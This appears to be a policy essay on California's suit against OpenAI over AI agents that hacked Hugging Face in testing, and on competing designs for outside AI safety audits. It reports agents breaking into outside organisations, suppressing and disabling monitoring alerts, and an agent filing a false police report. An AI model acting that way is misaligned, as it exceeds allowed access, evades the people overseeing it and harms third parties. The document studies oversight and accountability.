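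The state might have difficulty showing a breach of the framework, which didn't require safeguards during development for models rated below Critical. A lab could therefore follow its own rules and still have an accident like this one. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can also examine everything else the company told people about its testing.

### More than 80 incidents

In its complaint, the state says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

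The 80 incidents involving OpenAI's agents may not all have been attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Bonta called that attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* described the total as at least 80 reported cyber incidents. But International Business Times UK reports that OpenAI disclosed these cases itself and that nobody has separately confirmed them as cyberattacks. The complaint's opening account gives the total in the state's words and doesn't define "lost control", so the cases could range from an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website to one that broke into another company.

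The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation and says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI withheld details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". If this is true, about two months into his investigation even an attorney general with a subpoena had received less than he needed. OpenAI may say that it was still gathering the records or had legal grounds to withhold some of them, and a judge can settle that kind of dispute more quickly than the rest of the case.

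OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the state seemed to be singling out his company for a problem that all the big labs had found. He said the company had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying such behaviour (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said OpenAI had cooperated constructively with the attorney general's office.

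OpenAI has a point about its rivals, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during tests. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, TheWrap reported. But other labs' accidents can't show that OpenAI told the truth about its own precautions. They are more relevant to the nuisance claim, where OpenAI could argue that even careful developers can't yet prevent such accidents. The state could reply that a company that can't contain its agents shouldn't connect them to systems from which they can reach the internet.

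The state's claim about misleading assurances looks stronger than its nuisance claim. OpenAI has admitted that it didn't monitor its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. If it told the public at the time that it had constant oversight of these tests, the state can compare that assurance with the admission. The state still has to prove exactly what OpenAI said and that people were likely to misunderstand it. The nuisance claim depends more on harm that might happen later, such as an attack on a hospital or a power grid.

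Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The two employees' warnings about poor monitoring would help him prove this, if the accounts of those warnings are accurate. OpenAI's timeline would also help, because it shows that staff knew about unauthorised behaviour weeks before the attack.

Labs and outside assessors have to remove a model's protections to measure what it can do, so a court will need to be careful with the state's objection that OpenAI deliberately does this during testing. OpenAI's more serious mistake was to run such a test in an environment that the agents could escape. A court could make these tests safer by ordering OpenAI to contain and monitor them, but requiring every safeguard to stay on would make dangerous abilities harder to find.

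Days before California sued, four non-profits filed a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. According to Mint, they want a court to stop the companies from developing more advanced AI, a much broader demand than California's. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents at more than one lab, including one in which an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. The non-profits are suing under the same Unfair Competition Law as California, but private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the conduct.

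### Will labs disclose less if courts use their reports against them?

California's complaint relies heavily on what OpenAI chose to publish. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites an early October report by OpenAI that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a November research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Because of the complaint, a cautious lawyer at another lab might advise against publishing similar findings.

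Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting supports that worry, because a lab that expects a lawsuit after it reports an incident has more reason to stay quiet. The lawsuit could also discourage other labs from searching their past runs for misbehaviour the way OpenAI did after the attack.

But a rule that protected companies from their own disclosures would let them escape responsibility by confessing. OpenAI's disclosures also weren't entirely voluntary. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in before OpenAI said its agents were responsible, and OpenAI gave the figure of more than 80 to an attorney general who was investigating it. The state's deception claim is mainly about OpenAI's reassurances before the attack. OpenAI's later admissions are evidence that those reassurances were wrong. If companies could keep such evidence out of court, regulators would find it very hard to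 punish false safety assurances.

A little evidence suggests that an investigation alone doesn't stop a lab from disclosing incidents. On 16 September, after Bonta had announced his investigation, OpenAI published a new framework for disclosing incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", as Mint reports. It later published both of the reports that Bonta cites. But the gap between its public disclosures and the 80 incidents suggests that it did not disclose everything. It is too early to know how the lawsuit itself will affect labs, because disclosures that they had already prepared may continue to appear for some time.

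The penalties depend largely on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 at $2,500 each. That would be trivial for OpenAI, but it would set a bad precedent, because a lab would owe more for each incident its staff discovered. The court could instead count the misleading statements, or the people who received them, which might produce a much larger total and would give labs a reason to make their assurances accurate. It can also consider how serious and deliberate the conduct was when it sets the amount, so it could treat a lab that investigated thoroughly more leniently than one that hid its records.

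Legislators could make that leniency more predictable with the kind of rule Arlen and Kraakman prefer, which sets high penalties but reduces them for companies that monitor themselves properly. The full penalty could still apply if a lab conceals an incident or makes false statements about its safeguards. SB 53 does little of this. It punishes large labs for not reporting critical safety incidents, but most of the incidents labs have disclosed so far were probably too small to count as critical.

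## How do the proposals for required outside audits differ?

California can sue a lab for breaking its own safety framework but not for having a weak one. An outside audit has the same limit if it checks only whether the lab follows its framework, not whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. American lawmakers have proposed both compliance audits and adequacy assessments, but so far they have required only compliance audits.

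### Passing one check and failing the other

Imagine a lab that promises in its framework to test every new model on 20 hacking tasks before release, and to add safeguards if the model completes at least half. The lab gives a new model one attempt at each task. The model completes eight, so the lab releases it without extra safeguards. An auditor reads the records and finds that staff ran the right tests on time and that the right executive approved the release, so the lab passes its compliance audit.

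A second assessor judges adequacy. She gives the model ten attempts at each task, as a determined criminal might, and it completes 15 of the tasks. She also notices that the framework has no rules for the AI agents the lab uses internally. She concludes that the framework is inadequate, although the lab broke no promises.

Conversely, a lab that promised to check its monitoring every week but did so every ten days would fail a strict compliance audit, even if every ten days was often enough.

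Weak frameworks exist in practice. The models that attacked Hugging Face were below the level at which OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development. A compliance audit just before the attack could therefore have found nothing wrong on this point.

### Four designs

Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the four main designs that will definitely make labs hire an auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring a yearly compliance audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). The law firm Cooley describes the change as a move "from transparency to verification" (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026), though labs will still write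 most of the standard that auditors check them against. Their frameworks must cover certain subjects, including the risks of internal use (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The lab in the example would therefore have to write something about its internal agents, but it could promise very little and still comply.

California's SB 813 deals with auditors rather than labs. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026 together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. A lab can pay one at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

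SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor, though the headline of a news report by Ramos, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, gives the impression that it does. The law gives labs a modest reason to hire one, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can treat the fact that an audit took place as relevant, though not conclusive. An earlier version of the bill would have set up a new AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Newsom's November recommendations, which include mandatory independent testing, would go further than the final law.

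The third design is federal. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require both kinds of check, with duties that increase in three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer has also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It would have to publish a framework, follow it, and hire a third party to audit its compliance every year.
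- A very large frontier developer has had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion in the same period. It would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess the adequacy of its framework and safeguards, with a report at least every six months.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Each verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the lab at the same time, so the lab couldn't soften or block it first, which some labs' contracts with METR have allowed. Assessments would cover internal use as well as released models.

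The consequences of a bad report would depend on whether the audit checked compliance or adequacy. Following the framework would be a legal duty, so a failed compliance audit could lead to penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. After a bad adequacy report, the lab would have 14 days to explain its planned response, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the plan was enough. The bill's list of punishable violations doesn't include leaving inadequate safeguards in place by itself, but the Under Secretary could make some corrections compulsory through later rules.

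A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use, initially for up to 45 days, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobedience. Unless the later rules prevented it, a lab with inadequate safeguards but no imminent catastrophic risk could publish its unfavorable report and continue its work.

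Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees the same day. It doesn't appear to have gone further, and, like the federal whistleblower bill, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

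The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary, one-page agreement. It has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors who receive the reports. The external auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides how its controls are intended to operate, so the review is closer to a compliance audit than to an adequacy assessment. In early December the signatories promised to hire their auditors by the end of the month.

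| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: adequacy assessment | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Law; criteria due by 2028 | Bill, not passed | Bill, not passed | Signed, voluntary |
| What does the auditor check? | The lab's compliance | Controls needed to comply with state law, or an AI system's risks | Whether the lab followed its framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | Whether the lab's controls work as intended |
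| Against what standard? | The Act's duties, including the lab's own framework | Methods the auditor proposes and the state reviews | The lab's own framework, above a federal minimum | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | The lab's own intentions |
| Who picks and pays? | Lab | Lab, if it wants an audit | Lab | Lab, from a licensed list | Lab |
| Who sees the report? | The public, on terms the Act sets | No duty to publish an audit | The public, with redactions; the Under Secretary in full | The Under Secretary in full; the public, with redactions | The board committee |
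| What follows a bad one? | Possible state penalties | Nothing automatic | Penalties of up to $1 million a day per violation | A written response; suspension in an emergency | The board committee should get it fixed |

### How much risk is acceptable?

An adequacy assessment needs a definition of "good enough". Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This test could produce strange results if they simply multiplied likelihood by size.

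Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits but has a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $50 billion, less than the benefits, so the model passes. A second model is expected to bring $1 billion in benefits and has a 0.2% chance of causing the same disaster. Its expected harm is $2 billion, so it fails, although it is 25 times less likely to cause the disaster. The lab would probably supply the estimate of benefits, and most of the people at risk would have no say. A fixed limit on catastrophic risk, whatever the benefits, would prevent the riskier model from passing while the safer one fails.

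Any limit would still depend on measurements that assessors can't yet make well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and finds that there is little agreement about the main risks. Yet the Under Secretary would have only 180 days to write minimum requirements for assessments.

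Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels deal with the shortage of good methods by letting auditors start with limited checks and work up to more thorough ones. A big advantage is that readers of a report would know how much the auditor could have missed. But an assurance level measures the auditor's confidence and doesn't define acceptable risk, so two auditors at the same level could agree on all the facts about a lab and still disagree about whether it should release its model. Someone would still have to write the outside standards that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use.

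These difficulties are a good reason to begin with compliance audits, which at least have a written standard, but not to leave out adequacy assessments. A lab uses the same imperfect measurements to decide how much risk to accept every time it releases a model, and an adequacy assessment would give someone else a chance to question that decision.

### Who should do the checking?

The Trump administration prefers to let labs arrange their own audits. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reports that after the Accord meeting, the president told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". The best argument for this approach is speed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg praised the Accord because the leaders of every major American lab had committed to it. Illinois's audits, by contrast, won't start until 2028. Detailed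 legal rules could also be out of date by the time they took effect. The Accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

The Accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it and gives no agency the job of monitoring compliance. National Law Review points out that it also doesn't define who counts as independent or require companies to publish audit results. Companies have a patchy record of keeping their 2023 promises to the White House, which gives little reason to expect that they will follow the Accord voluntarily.

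Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want a market of private verifiers licensed by the government. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill "the most promising legislative proposal to date for governing risks from frontier AI". He likes that Congress wouldn't be "baking detailed technical standards into law". Verifiers could update their methods as models changed, and would judge whether a lab's framework, if followed properly, was adequate. Fathom, a non-profit that developed this approach and was the source of California's SB 813, takes no donations from corporations, including frontier labs, but it still has a stake in the success of its own idea.

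The main objection is that verifiers might compete for clients by being lenient. A lab would choose its own verifier, and the bill doesn't require rotation or stop a lab from replacing a strict verifier with a milder one. The Gujarat trial and the Enron scandal both showed how audits can fail when the auditor depends on the client.

The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the lab had failed to fix it. A lenient verifier could lose its whole business. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated auditors' measurements. But the bill doesn't require these checks, whereas auditors in Gujarat knew that some would happen. Requiring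 a random check of every verifier each year would be a simple improvement.

Another part of the bill could encourage carelessness. If a model caused a catastrophe, nobody could sue the verifier unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be sued even then. Some protection is sensible, because a small organisation could not pay for such a disaster and might refuse the work. But the bill would protect a negligent verifier completely rather than just cap the damages, whereas Brundage and colleagues want government to punish negligent auditors.

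A government agency could do the assessments itself, so that assessors wouldn't depend on payment from the labs they assess. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* gives another reason for a federal role, arguing that the government has "unique capabilities that no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence, expertise in defending against nuclear and biological weapons, and secure computers. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, for example, may require comparing its answers with secret information that most private auditors couldn't see.

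The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already evaluates models before and after release under voluntary agreements. Its recent leadership changes show why critics doubt that government could do all the auditing. Chris Fall became its director in 2026 after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job within four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Labs and the public would find it hard to rely on an agency with such unstable leadership, even if its tests are sound.

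Public agencies also have to recruit many of their experts from the industry they oversee. Officials who come from labs, or hope to work for one, may be too friendly to them. A political appointee could use a safety review to pressure a company for reasons unrelated to safety. The FRONTIER Act would limit that danger by making its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Labs could challenge a final order in court.

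The government would still need its own expertise under private verification. The Under Secretary would have to judge whether each verifier's methods were adequate, and officials who couldn't assess a model themselves would struggle to do this, as the FAA did with Boeing's plane. The most sensible arrangement is probably for private verifiers to do most of the assessments, and for a well-staffed agency to repeat some of them and handle those that need classified information.

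### Smaller labs

Compulsory audits could help the biggest companies by making it more expensive to compete with them. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds address most of this concern. The smallest company required to have a compliance audit would have spent an average of about $333 million a year on AI development, and by Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a limited audit would cost less than 0.2% of that. Delays may be a bigger problem than cost, because qualified assessors are scarce and large labs could book most of them.

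Smaller labs have better reason to complain about rules they can't see or influence. In August 2026, some objected that the federal government had not published its framework for reviewing frontier models (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The Accord could create a similar problem, since its signatories plan to develop standards that other companies may later have to follow.

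The thresholds could also exempt a company that ought to have an audit. A company has to exceed both the revenue and the spending limits, so one that spent $3 billion on a powerful model, used it only internally and earned little from it would need neither kind of check. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law.

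### One national rule or several state ones

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as examples of laws this clause targets. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, as saying it would give developers "clear rules of the road". A single national audit would save labs from repeating much of the same work for different states.

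So far, though, state laws are less of a patchwork than this argument suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three states use "the same core regulatory template". State lawmakers also acted while Congress didn't. Jerry McNerney, the senator who wrote SB 813, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so" (Sen. McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

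The override could leave a period when neither state nor federal rules apply. It has no starting date, so it would apparently take effect as soon as the bill became law, while labs would have up to a year to publish a federal framework and hire their first compliance auditor. If the bill became law in March 2027, California might be unable to enforce its framework rules from that month, and the federal ones might not apply until March 2028. Adequacy assessments could start even later, because the Under Secretary would first have to write rules and license a verifier. Congress could easily fix this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began.

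States would keep some powers. Their attorneys general could request labs' reports and sue over violations of the federal law. States could still use general laws that don't target AI developers, like the ones California is using against OpenAI. The bill would also give the public an outside judgement of whether the largest labs' safeguards are good enough, which none of the three state laws does. Giving up state audit laws for this could be worthwhile, but only if the federal checks were strong and started on time.

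### Why OpenAI and Anthropic support outside audits

Both companies signed the Accord, which calls controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI had already published its blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders.

Both labs may well be sincere. Common rules would make it harder for less cautious rivals to gain an advantage, as OpenAI argued after its own pauses. They have also let METR examine their work and accepted some embarrassing findings.

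But audits could also benefit them commercially. OpenAI and Anthropic already work with outside assessors, so a requirement would probably change less for them than for competitors that don't. Labs can also use a favourable audit to reassure customers and courts. These benefits don't make their support insincere, but outsiders can't tell from a lab's support for audits in general how much control it is willing to give up.

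Under the Accord, a lab chooses its auditor, defines what its controls should do and can keep the audit results private. Both companies also reportedly sought strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. A lab would give stronger evidence that it accepts outside oversight if it publicly supported a law that let someone else find its safeguards inadequate and order it to fix them.
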